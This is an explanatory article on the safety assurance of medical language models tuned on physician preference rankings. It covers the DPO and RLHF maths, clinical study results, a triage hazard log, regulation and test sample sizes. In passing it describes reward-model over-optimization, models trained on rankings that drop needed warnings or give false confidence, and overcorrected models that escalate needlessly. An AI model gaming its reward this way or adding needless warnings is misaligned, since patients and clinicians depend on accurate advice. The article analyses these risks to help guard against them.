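# Clinical safety assurance for models trained on physician preference rankings

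## How physician rankings train a medical model

A medical language model is a program that writes text in response to clinical requests, such as answering a patient's question, suggesting a diagnosis, or turning a recorded visit into a note. Developers usually start with a general model, which has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and then adapt it for medicine. One way is to show physicians several answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and train the model to write more answers like those. Anyone who wants to use such a model in patient care needs evidence that it is acceptably safe for its intended task, and clinical safety assurance is the work of gathering and testing that evidence.

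Physicians' preferences seem like a good starting point because physicians know medicine, and picking the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a perfect one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the lower effort as a reason the field moved from expert demonstrations to comparisons. How much these preferences can contribute to a safety claim depends on what training extracts from them, which is mostly determined by a few short formulas.

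### From a clinical prompt to a tuned model

Suppose a 70-year-old man on the blood thinner warfarin asks which painkiller he can take for a sore knee. His question is the clinical prompt. Developers have normally already put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. They have the SFT model write several answers to the prompt, say four. Answer A recommends paracetamol, gives a daily limit and tells him to mention it to his warfarin clinic. Answer B only recommends paracetamol. Answer C tells him to ask a pharmacist. Answer D recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone on warfarin.

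A physician, the ranker, orders the answers from best to worst as A, B, C, D. This order is a preference ranking. The developers collect such rankings for hundreds or thousands of prompts and can then use them in two ways.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score predicting how well rankers would like the answer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers.

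Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was developed outside medicine. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Few medical projects have close to that many rankers or rankings, which is one reason direct preference optimization (DPO) has become attractive in medicine.

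### The arithmetic of a ranking

To turn "the physician preferred A to B" into something a computer can train on, developers assume that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the larger the gap between two rewards, the more reliably people choose the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model gives this an exact form:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the probability that a physician would choose A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

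Training the reward model means estimating unknown rewards that make the physicians' observed choices probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores 2 and the loser scores 1, and 1.31 if those scores are reversed. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss.

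Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Subtracting 10 from both, so that A scores −8 and B scores −9, leaves the probability at 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that the example answers written by its contractors averaged zero. Zero on such a scale is a convention and does not mark a boundary between acceptable and dangerous answers.

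For a full ranking there is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats the ranker as choosing the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(A, B, C, D) = exp(r(A)) / S(A, B, C, D) × exp(r(B)) / S(B, C, D) × exp(r(C)) / S(C, D)

Here S is the sum of exp(r) over the answers in the brackets. If the four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three factors are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. Their product, 0.31, is the probability of this order. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so random ordering would produce this one about 4 percent of the time. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

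Developers often split the ranking into pairs instead. Four answers ranked from A (best) to D (worst) give six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so they produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

These pairs are not independent evidence, because once the physician has put A over B, B over C and C over D, the other three follow. Six unrelated yes-or-no questions could come out in 64 ways, but four answers can be ranked in only 24. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the physician misses the warfarin interaction and ranks the ibuprofen answer first instead of last because it reads well, that oversight reverses three of the six pairs. The InstructGPT team encountered this problem in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, a single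 pass over the data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together. A dataset of 6,000 pairs may therefore hold only 1,000 clinical judgments, so an assessor should count judgments rather than pairs.

DPO starts from the same assumptions. RLHF tries to maximise the average reward, minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the SFT model. (The penalty is there to limit over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.) This problem has a known exact solution. Write π₀ for the probability that the SFT model gives an answer and π for the probability under the ideal tuned model. Then π is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), and solving for the reward gives

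r = β log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the reward model disappears with it. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

In this example, β is 0.1, the default in their experiments, A is the preferred answer and D is the rejected one. At the start, the tuned model is identical to the SFT model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A twice as probable as before and D half as probable, the term inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would also fall to 0.63 if A became half as probable and D one-eighth as probable, because it depends only on the ratio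 between the two changes. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that the preferred answer has become more probable.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. However, an RLHF pipeline contains a reward model that an assessor can test on its own. DPO produces no separate reward model, and the reward exists only implicitly, as a ratio of two models' probabilities.

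### What DPO has added on clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) directly compared SFT and DPO in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They used two small open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B v2, and fewer than 5,000 training examples per task, which they consider a realistic amount for a single hospital system. For each task, they tuned the model with SFT, trained the best SFT version further with DPO, and compared the original, SFT and DPO versions on held-out test cases.

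There were four tasks. In classification, the model had to distinguish a urinary tract infection from white cells in the urine when the patient has no symptoms (300 training examples). In clinical reasoning, it answered licensing-exam questions with the multiple-choice options removed (4,095 examples). In summarization, it condensed a synthetic discharge note into two or three sentences (4,500 examples). In triage, it sorted real patient messages from Stanford clinics by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply (1,300 examples). The F1-score in the table combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. A score of 1 is perfect.

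| Task and measure | Model | Base | SFT | DPO after SFT | P value, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, F1 | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | .55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >.99 |
| Clinical reasoning, accuracy | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | .003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | .004 |
| Summarization, 1 to 5 | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <.001 |
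| Triage by responder, F1 | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | <.001 |
| Triage by urgency, F1 | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >.99 |

(The article gives both values for Mistral's SFT score on triage by responder, one in the abstract and one in the results.)

Savage and colleagues set their significance threshold at P = .01 because they were testing five measures. DPO met that threshold in seven of the ten comparisons. It did not improve classification, where a fixed rule decides the answer and SFT had already brought both models close to perfect. They suggest that SFT strengthens word associations, while contrast with a bad answer helps a model learn subtler patterns, but the experiments don't show why DPO helped. DPO also took roughly two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

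The reasoning result is the most reliable of these, because at least two physicians graded every answer and agreed on 97.2 percent of them. On 410 test questions, an improvement of eight percentage points means about 33 more correct answers for Llama3, which still got 64 percent of the questions wrong. Larger and newer models do much better on questions like these, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current systems. Still, a model can improve significantly through preference tuning and remain unacceptable for use in a clinic.

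### Who chose the preferred answer

DPO requires a preferred and a rejected answer for every prompt, and the algorithm runs the same way wherever they come from. In the Savage study, no physician chose between two model answers to make the training pairs.

For classification and triage, the preferred answer was a physician's label and the rejected answer was the other label. Such a pair holds no more information than the label alone, because if a physician marks a message "urgent", the rejected answer can only be "nonurgent". The large gain on triage by responder must therefore come from how DPO uses the label or from further training, not from richer information about clinical preference. One physician author labeled the messages, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, which are presumably where clinical judgment matters most. For the reasoning task, the preferred answer was the exam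 key and the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option. For summarization, GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama2, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also graded the results, so the gains of 0.13 and 0.10 points may partly measure how closely the tuned models had come to resemble GPT-4.

For these reasons, the study's results are not evidence about physicians' rankings. This is not a fault in the study, which set out to compare training methods. The same caution applies to other medical work on preferences.

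Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, drew a flowchart of how a consultation should proceed, based on a doctor's expertise, and turned it into six rules. Annotators scored 2,400 dialogue samples against the rules, and the team used most of these to train a model to do the scoring automatically. That model then picked the better of two candidate replies, with candidates drawn from online consultations and ChatGPT. In tests with simulated patients, DPO on these pairs raised the rate of correct diagnoses from 39.1 to 56.7 percent for one base model. Physicians' knowledge shaped the pairs through the flowchart rather than through free choice between replies. Dou and colleagues avoided free choice because some doctors collect all the facts before offering a diagnosis, while others guess early and then test the guess, and they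 suspected that a model trained on both habits would learn neither.

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent dataset of about 50,000 medical examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted a list of criteria for each prompt, and medical professionals corrected the drafts in batches of 500. GPT-4.1, rather than a physician, then judged the answers against the criteria to decide which was better. Its judgments matched those of human experts 93.2 percent of the time. Licensed physicians annotated a separate test set of 795 cases.

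*Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, partly on physicians' rankings, to write outpatient notes from doctor-patient conversations. The first round of preference training automatically labeled a note by Gemini 1.0 Pro as preferred and the model's own note as rejected, an assumption the team checked by reading samples. Three licensed internists then ranked the model's output. For 147 conversations, the current model wrote three versions of each note section, and the internists ordered them by picking the best and the worst, judging readiness for clinical use, correctness and format. They also made small corrections to the best version, including factual ones, so the preferred text was partly a physician's own writing. The team stopped after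 two rounds of this because the physicians' labeling took more time than any other step.

Three other physicians then rated notes from 40 new conversations without knowing who or what wrote them. Of their individual ratings of the tuned model's notes, 90.4 percent were "acceptable" or better. The model's notes scored slightly higher than physicians' notes on readiness for real use and slightly lower on accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. One physician also checked the notes he had marked down for accuracy or completeness, including 31 from the tuned model, for potential harm and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but it rests on one reader and constructed conversations. The team ran no significance tests on the ratings.

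### Better and safe

The gap between readiness and accuracy in the note study is small, but it shows that a physician's overall preference reflects several things, including safety. Geng and colleagues argue that models trained on such pairs fail to separate safety from fluent writing. Rankings also depend on the instructions. During training, the InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because it cared most about those. The same person could reasonably rank the same two answers in opposite orders under the two instructions.

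A ranking gives only the order of the answers, even when the physician judges them on safety alone. Suppose all four answers to the man on warfarin recommend ibuprofen, and one includes a sensible dose and a warning about stomach upset while the others include less. The physician can still rank them. The ranking yields six pairs in the usual form, the reward model learns to score the best answer above the rest, and DPO raises its probability relative to the others. Four safe answers would have produced data in the same form. Showing that the answers physicians prefer are safe enough for a patient to act on therefore requires separate evidence.

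## Setting the safety claim: intended use, hazards and limits

Before anyone can test whether a model is safe enough, someone has to write down what it will do, for which patients, and how often it may fail. This statement is the top-level claim of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim determines which tests matter. A model that shortens discharge letters and a model that tells patients whether to go to hospital need different evidence, even if the same physicians ranked the answers for both.

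### Writing the claim

Suppose a group of general practices in England wants a tuned model to draft triage advice. A patient describes a problem in an online form, the model proposes an urgency level and a reply, and a nurse decides what to send. "The model gives safe triage advice" would be useless as a claim, because almost any test result would fit it. A version that a test could show to be false looks like this:

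> When a registered adult patient sends a request in English through the online form during opening hours, the model drafts an urgency level and a reply. A triage nurse reads the patient's message, then the draft, and corrects or rejects the draft if necessary before sending anything. The practices do not use the model for children, pregnant patients, medication doses or telephone calls. Of the messages that contain a red flag, no more than 1 in 1,000 lead to a draft that would delay urgent care if the nurse sent it unchanged.

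A red flag is a symptom or fact that calls for urgent assessment. The practices offer the form for routine problems, but patients don't always recognise an emergency, so some forms will contain red flags.

Most of these parts are standard in device regulation. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, the professional who will use it and the patient population. It also recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the validation results, so that users can judge whether these apply to their patients.

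Excluding a use only helps if something enforces the exclusion. A pregnant patient may not mention the pregnancy, so the intake form needs a question about it. Even if dosing questions are excluded, a patient on warfarin may ask about a knee problem and a dose in the same sentence. The developers have to decide whether the model then drafts a reply to the knee question alone or no reply at all. Each exclusion therefore becomes a design requirement with its own test.

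The nurse's check is the part of the claim that people most easily take for granted. If the model misses 1 red flag in 100 and the nurse catches nine of every ten misses, 1 red flag in 1,000 gets through. If the nurse catches only half, 1 in 200 gets through. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the nurse is as good at catching the model's misses as at catching red flags in general. That is optimistic, because a vague message is hard for both of them and a confidently worded draft may make the nurse less watchful. This second effect is called automation bias, a clinician's tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt. It considers the bias stronger when time is short, but cites only a 2004 aerospace conference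 paper for this.

For this reason, the example's limit applies to the draft before the nurse sees it. A developer who wants to count the nurse's check as a safeguard needs a second limit for the replies that reach patients, and evidence from nurses working with this model at their normal pace.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If the practices handle 200,000 messages a year and 2 percent contain a red flag, a model exactly at the limit would produce four dangerous drafts a year. Whether four is acceptable depends partly on how often red flags are missed now. If nurses working alone miss 1 in 100, a limit of 1 in 1,000 could reject a model that is safer than current practice. If they miss 1 in 10,000, the same limit could accept a model that is more dangerous. The people who set the limit should therefore measure current practice first, and write the limit down before seeing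 the model's results.

### A hazard log for the triage model

A hazard is a way the system could contribute to patient harm. The hazard log lists each hazard, what the developers have done about it, and their evidence that it worked. Some hazards, such as a reply going to the wrong patient, would exist in any triage software. The log below covers the hazards that preference training could add or make worse, and two more that tend to result from attempts to control those hazards.

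| Hazard | Worst credible harm | Possible cause | Control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft reads well but misses a red flag | Death or permanent disability | Rankers reward clear, complete-looking answers and overlook the same red flag | A separate red-flag check on the patient's message; the nurse reads the message first | Failure count on red-flag cases, graded without reference to preference |
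| False confidence: the draft gives a firm answer when a key fact is missing | Death or permanent disability | Rankers prefer definite answers to hedged ones | The draft must ask for the missing fact or pass the case to the nurse | Matched cases with and without the key fact |
| Lost caution: the tuned model drops urgent advice that the SFT model gave | Death or permanent disability | Rankers mark down needless warnings, and the model learns to omit needed ones too | Training cases in which the cautious answer is right; no release if urgent advice declines on red-flag cases | The same cases run through both models, with every lost warning reviewed |
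| Weakness in a specialty with few rankings | Depends on the specialty | Few rankers know the field, so rankings from other fields dominate | Exclude the specialty until it has enough evidence | Separate results, with case counts, for each specialty |
| The draft sends too many people to hospital | Moderate for each patient, large in total | Developers overcorrect for the hazards above | A second limit, on needless urgent advice | Failure count on routine cases |
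| The nurse accepts a wrong draft | Death or permanent disability | Automation bias, time pressure | The nurse records an urgency level before the draft appears | Nurses tested on drafts with planted errors |

The first hazard is that physicians may prefer a draft that leaves out something urgent, and training would then make such drafts more likely. Suppose the man on warfarin writes that he slipped on the stairs yesterday, banged his head and hurt his knee, and asks which painkiller he can take. The draft repeats answer A, the paracetamol advice that was best when he only had a sore knee. It doesn't address the blow to the head, which needs urgent assessment because he takes a blood thinner and could be bleeding in the brain. A physician who is ranking quickly and thinking about painkillers could well put this draft first.

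False confidence can come from the choice of training cases as well as from the rankings. Triage data without ambiguous messages, like the set that Savage and colleagues used, give a model few examples in which the right response is to ask another question. Lost caution is harder to notice because it begins with a reasonable preference. Most people with a cold don't need to hear about sepsis, and a physician who ranks the shorter answer first is right in each of those cases. But these rankings don't show when a warning is needed, so a model trained on them may omit it then too. Both mechanisms are plausible, but developers have to measure how often they occur in medical models.

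A model's average results can look good even when it performs badly in one specialty. If 10,000 rankings include 60 on eye problems, the model could get every eye case wrong and its overall results would barely change. The safest control is to exclude eye problems from the intended use. That changes the safety claim, which is a reason to write the claim and the hazard log together.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks risk controls in order of preference: safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A note reminding the nurse to watch for head injuries is a warning, so it ranks last. The separate red-flag check ranks higher, but it needs its own evidence, because a keyword filter that finds "banged my head" may miss "my skull took the worst of it".

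A full log also gives each hazard a likelihood. The table omits that column because nobody knows the likelihoods before testing, and people tend to treat a guess in a formal document as fact. A log's layout can also mislead. The NHS England template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and Safehand, a firm that trains people to use the template, describes widely differing interpretations of both terms in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 Standards Part 6* (2025). One team might ignore the nurse's check when rating a hazard, while another counts it as an existing control and gives the same system a lower rating. Teams should state which controls they assumed for each rating.

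### What regulators and standards bodies require

ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, is the most general of the relevant documents. Manufacturers who follow it identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks, and judge the remaining risk against criteria they set themselves, because the standard does not specify acceptable risk levels.

In England, two NHS standards require the paperwork described above. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it, so both the model's developer and the practices would have duties. NHS England lists both standards as "Active", with a publication date of 7 June 2018 (the official entry for DCB0129 is *Clinical Risk Management*, 2018). Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documentation. When NHS England assesses a product,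 it asks for evidence that includes a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log (*Clinical Safety*, NHS England).

The legal force of the two standards is changing. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that compliance is "legally required" of developers. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says more precisely that, under the current versions, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, which took effect in July 2025 and can also apply to IT suppliers from February 2026. Future revisions of the two standards are likely to use these powers. The review also acknowledges that AI has risks which the current standards "do not adequately address", and all of NHS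 England's 2025 focus groups identified critical gaps, including AI governance. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the 2018 versions still apply for now.

In the United States, the first question is whether the triage model is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its final guidance on decision support software, and the version in force is dated 29 January 2026. The guidance is not legally binding.

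The triage model probably fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation when the task is critical and time-sensitive. The FDA gives two similar examples. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway for a professional to review, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury is a device under its oversight. The man's sore knee resembles the chronic case and his head injury resembles the acute one, but both arrive through the same form and go to the same model. The developer can't know in advance which messages will be urgent, because the model is used to identify them. Removing the nurse would not change the model's status, since software that gives its recommendations directly to patients also counts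 as a device.

For AI devices specifically, the FDA has one relevant draft and one discussion paper. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), carries the label "Not for implementation", and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda. It covers what a developer should submit for review, including, as Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* summarizes it, details of data collection, annotation and the reference standard for both training and test data. (Planned changes to a model after authorization have separate guidance, which is final.)

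The FDA discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* came out on 18 August 2026 and is open for comment until 19 October. The FDA stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper outlines a grid whose two axes are how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares these axes to probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is loose because greater independence makes an error more likely to reach the patient, but the probability of harm also depends on the error rate, which has to come from testing.

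According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper places advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain high on its grid, even though the advice is "just information", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower it. The proposed tests would check whether a model recognizes emergencies, resists over-reassuring patients, and avoids false confidence, which the paper treats as a safety failure. The paper also counts needless escalation as harm. Developers would fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and people independent of the developer would judge the answers.

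The paper does not settle how much evidence is enough. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not match regions of the grid to levels of testing, and that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA asks for suggestions on sample size and asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz thinks the question of how to construct acceptance criteria should have come first. A developer who applies now has to propose and defend a limit.

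If the developer also sold the model in the European Union, two more laws would apply. Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. The EU AI Act (2024) treats AI in such products as high-risk and adds duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. It also separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A 2026 amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A triage tool might come under either category, so the earlier date is safer to plan for.

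None of these documents appears to contain a requirement written for preference data, though their general duties apply to it. A physician's ranking is a kind of annotation, so a developer could reasonably describe the rankers, their instructions and their disagreements under annotation. But even perfectly documented rankings can't serve as a reference standard for safety, because that standard is supposed to represent the truth against which the device is right or wrong, and a ranking gives only an order.

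### How many clean cases a limit needs

Suppose the model handles n independent red-flag cases without a single severe failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under this "rule of three", an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 requires an n of about 3,000. For the 31 notes without potential harm in the study by Wang and colleagues, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 9 percent. That bound applies only to notes that a physician has already marked down.

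Failures raise the number quickly.

| Severe failures found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,800 |

The developers have to choose a row before they start testing. If they plan for 3,000 cases, find one failure and then extend the test to 4,700, hoping to find no others, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about 8 percent of the time instead of 5. If they retrain the model on the case it failed and rerun the same 3,000, the arithmetic no longer applies because the cases aren't all new to the model.

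The test also fails many good models. A model with a true failure rate of one in 3,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. A developer who expects a few failures is often better off planning a larger test that allows them.

The safety claim concerns only messages with a red flag. If 2 percent of messages have one, 3,000 ordinary messages contain only about 60. With no failures among those 60, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5 percent, fifty times the limit. Finding 3,000 red-flag messages would take about 150,000 ordinary ones. Developers will therefore search old records for red-flag cases or ask clinicians to write them, but the bound only covers cases like the ones in the sample. Invented emergencies tend to resemble textbook cases and miss, for example, the patient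 who mentions a blow to the head in passing. The FDA recognises a wider form of this problem in the discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. It says that the inputs and outputs of a generative device can vary so much that developers may be unable to test a representative sample.

The assumption developers break most easily is that test cases are independent. If they write 300 scenarios and reword each one ten times, they have 3,000 prompts, but a model that misses a head injury in one wording will often miss it in the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 545 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 180.

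Graders also make mistakes. If they notice only 80 percent of severe failures, it takes about 3,750 cases with no severe failures found to support the same limit. At five minutes a case, one grader would need more than 300 hours to review them.

The same arithmetic applies separately to every group the claim covers. Claiming a limit of 1 in 1,000 in each of twelve specialties would require about 36,000 red-flag cases. Few developers could collect that many, so most will have to either accept a looser limit with stronger controls in some specialties or leave those specialties out. If the developers have only 100 eye emergencies, even a perfect score leaves an upper bound of about 3 percent, and they can't claim a stricter limit for that group.

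### Why a win rate cannot support the claim

A safety claim should report a failure count. Developers who train on preferences usually have a win rate, the share of comparisons in which physicians prefer the tuned model's answer to another model's, and may be tempted to report that instead.

If 20 of 1,000 ordinary messages contain a red flag, and physicians prefer the tuned model's draft for 720 messages, including all 20 with a red flag, the model's win rate is 72 percent. If a second version misses every red flag and the physicians notice each time, it loses those 20 comparisons and its win rate falls to 70 percent. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points either way, so a model that misses every red flag would be hard to tell from one that misses none. If the physicians don't notice the misses, the second version's win rate is also 72 percent.

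More comparisons would narrow the margin of error, but the win rate would still depend on which model supplies the competing drafts. A draft that misses a head injury wins against one that misses it and also recommends ibuprofen. A dangerous model can therefore win 95 percent of its comparisons if the other model is poor, and a safe model can lose most of them if the other is excellent. Elsewhere in the safety case, a win rate can serve as evidence that the drafts would benefit nurses or patients, which someone must weigh against the remaining risk.

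Comparisons can support the safety claim if physicians compare the model's drafts with a clinical reference. According to Innolitics, one option in the FDA's discussion paper is to judge a device's open-ended answers against the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or against a median clinician in practice. With a panel, the physician would decide for each red-flag case whether the draft is at least as safe as the panel's reply. The developers can count each "no" as a failure and compare the resulting bound on the failure rate with their limit.

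## Choosing and checking the physicians who rank

Physicians who rank answers for training, or grade drafts for the safety claim, can act only on the dangerous errors they notice, and qualified physicians miss many. Biro and colleagues measured this in a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send." Four drafts contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt inadequately with the errors, and that physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts without editing them. All but one physician sent at least one error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Yet 75 percent of the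 physicians considered the drafts safe.

These rates may not carry over from editing to ranking, because seeing a safe answer next to a dangerous one may make the danger easier to spot. But they do show that a medical licence doesn't guarantee that someone will catch the error.

### What the rankers need to know

Whether a physician is suitable to rank depends on the hazards in the hazard log. For the triage model in the English practices, the developers would need to check at least the following.

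| Requirement | Why the triage model needs it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | It confirms basic training and accountability | The General Medical Council's public register |
| Specialty | Each specialty has its own red flags | The GP or specialist register |
| Seniority | Junior doctors have seen few of the rare emergencies | Years in the current role, not just since qualifying |
| Current practice | Skills fade and advice changes | A rota or employer's letter for the past year |
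| Local guidelines | Urgency levels and referral routes differ between countries | A short test on the guidance in force |
| Language | Patients describe emergencies in everyday words | Test cases in patients' own wording |

A senior physician may be a poor choice to rank answers outside their specialty. An ophthalmologist with 30 years of experience is the right person to rank answers about sudden loss of vision, but may not have assessed a head injury since training. GPs and emergency physicians are the better choice for ranking answers to undiagnosed patients. Experienced triage nurses may be even better at judging a written message, since they do it every day, and a developer could test them the same way as the physicians.

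In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google's study of a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE, three specialists rated each scenario, and they rated only scenarios in their own field. Google's earlier study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), used nine clinicians from the US, the UK and India, with one clinician per answer. A panel from three countries is reasonable for general health questions, but the developers of the English triage model would also have to show that the American and Indian clinicians know how urgent referral works in the NHS.

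### Who ranked in three real projects

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in a medical question, read answers from two randomly chosen models and choose the answer they prefer, "tie" or "neither". They sign in through Doximity, a professional network that confirms US licences, or with the identification number the US assigns to healthcare providers. Clinicians outside the US also supply credentials, but nobody verifies them. By November 2025, 357 users from 106 subspecialties had submitted 1,571 preferences. Over 84 percent of those who stated their credentials were physicians, and 62 percent of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience.

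This is good evidence about which answers clinicians like when they ask their own questions. It is weak evidence about any one specialty, because the average user contributed about four preferences and the leading model was compared only 13 times in neurology. A more serious problem for safety is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of a confident wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may too often prefer answers that are "incorrect but persuasive".

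The clinicians also worked quickly, spending a median of 55 seconds on each pair. The median preferred answer was 4,386 characters long and the median losing answer 3,804, so a typical pair contains roughly 1,300 words and takes about five minutes to read. Some clinicians will have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but probably fewer than half read both in full.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 pairs of answers to health questions from real chatbot users, who had already said which answer they preferred. Three physicians then relabeled each pair, and the majority decided. The 111 physicians came mostly from surgery and internal medicine and included both attending and chief physicians. They also reviewed grading criteria that GPT-5.1 had drafted for each pair. The work took 632.2 hours at $24 an hour. If that total covers both labeling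 and review, the physicians averaged less than two minutes per label, even if reviewing the criteria took no time.

Three labels per pair show where physicians disagree, which a single label can't. The design supports a claim about what practising physicians from a broad mix of specialties prefer. But a majority vote is a poor way to find rare dangers. If one physician notices that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin and two don't, the majority label favors the answer that recommends ibuprofen. A developer using such labels for safety should send every pair that even one physician marks "unsafe" to a specialist for review.

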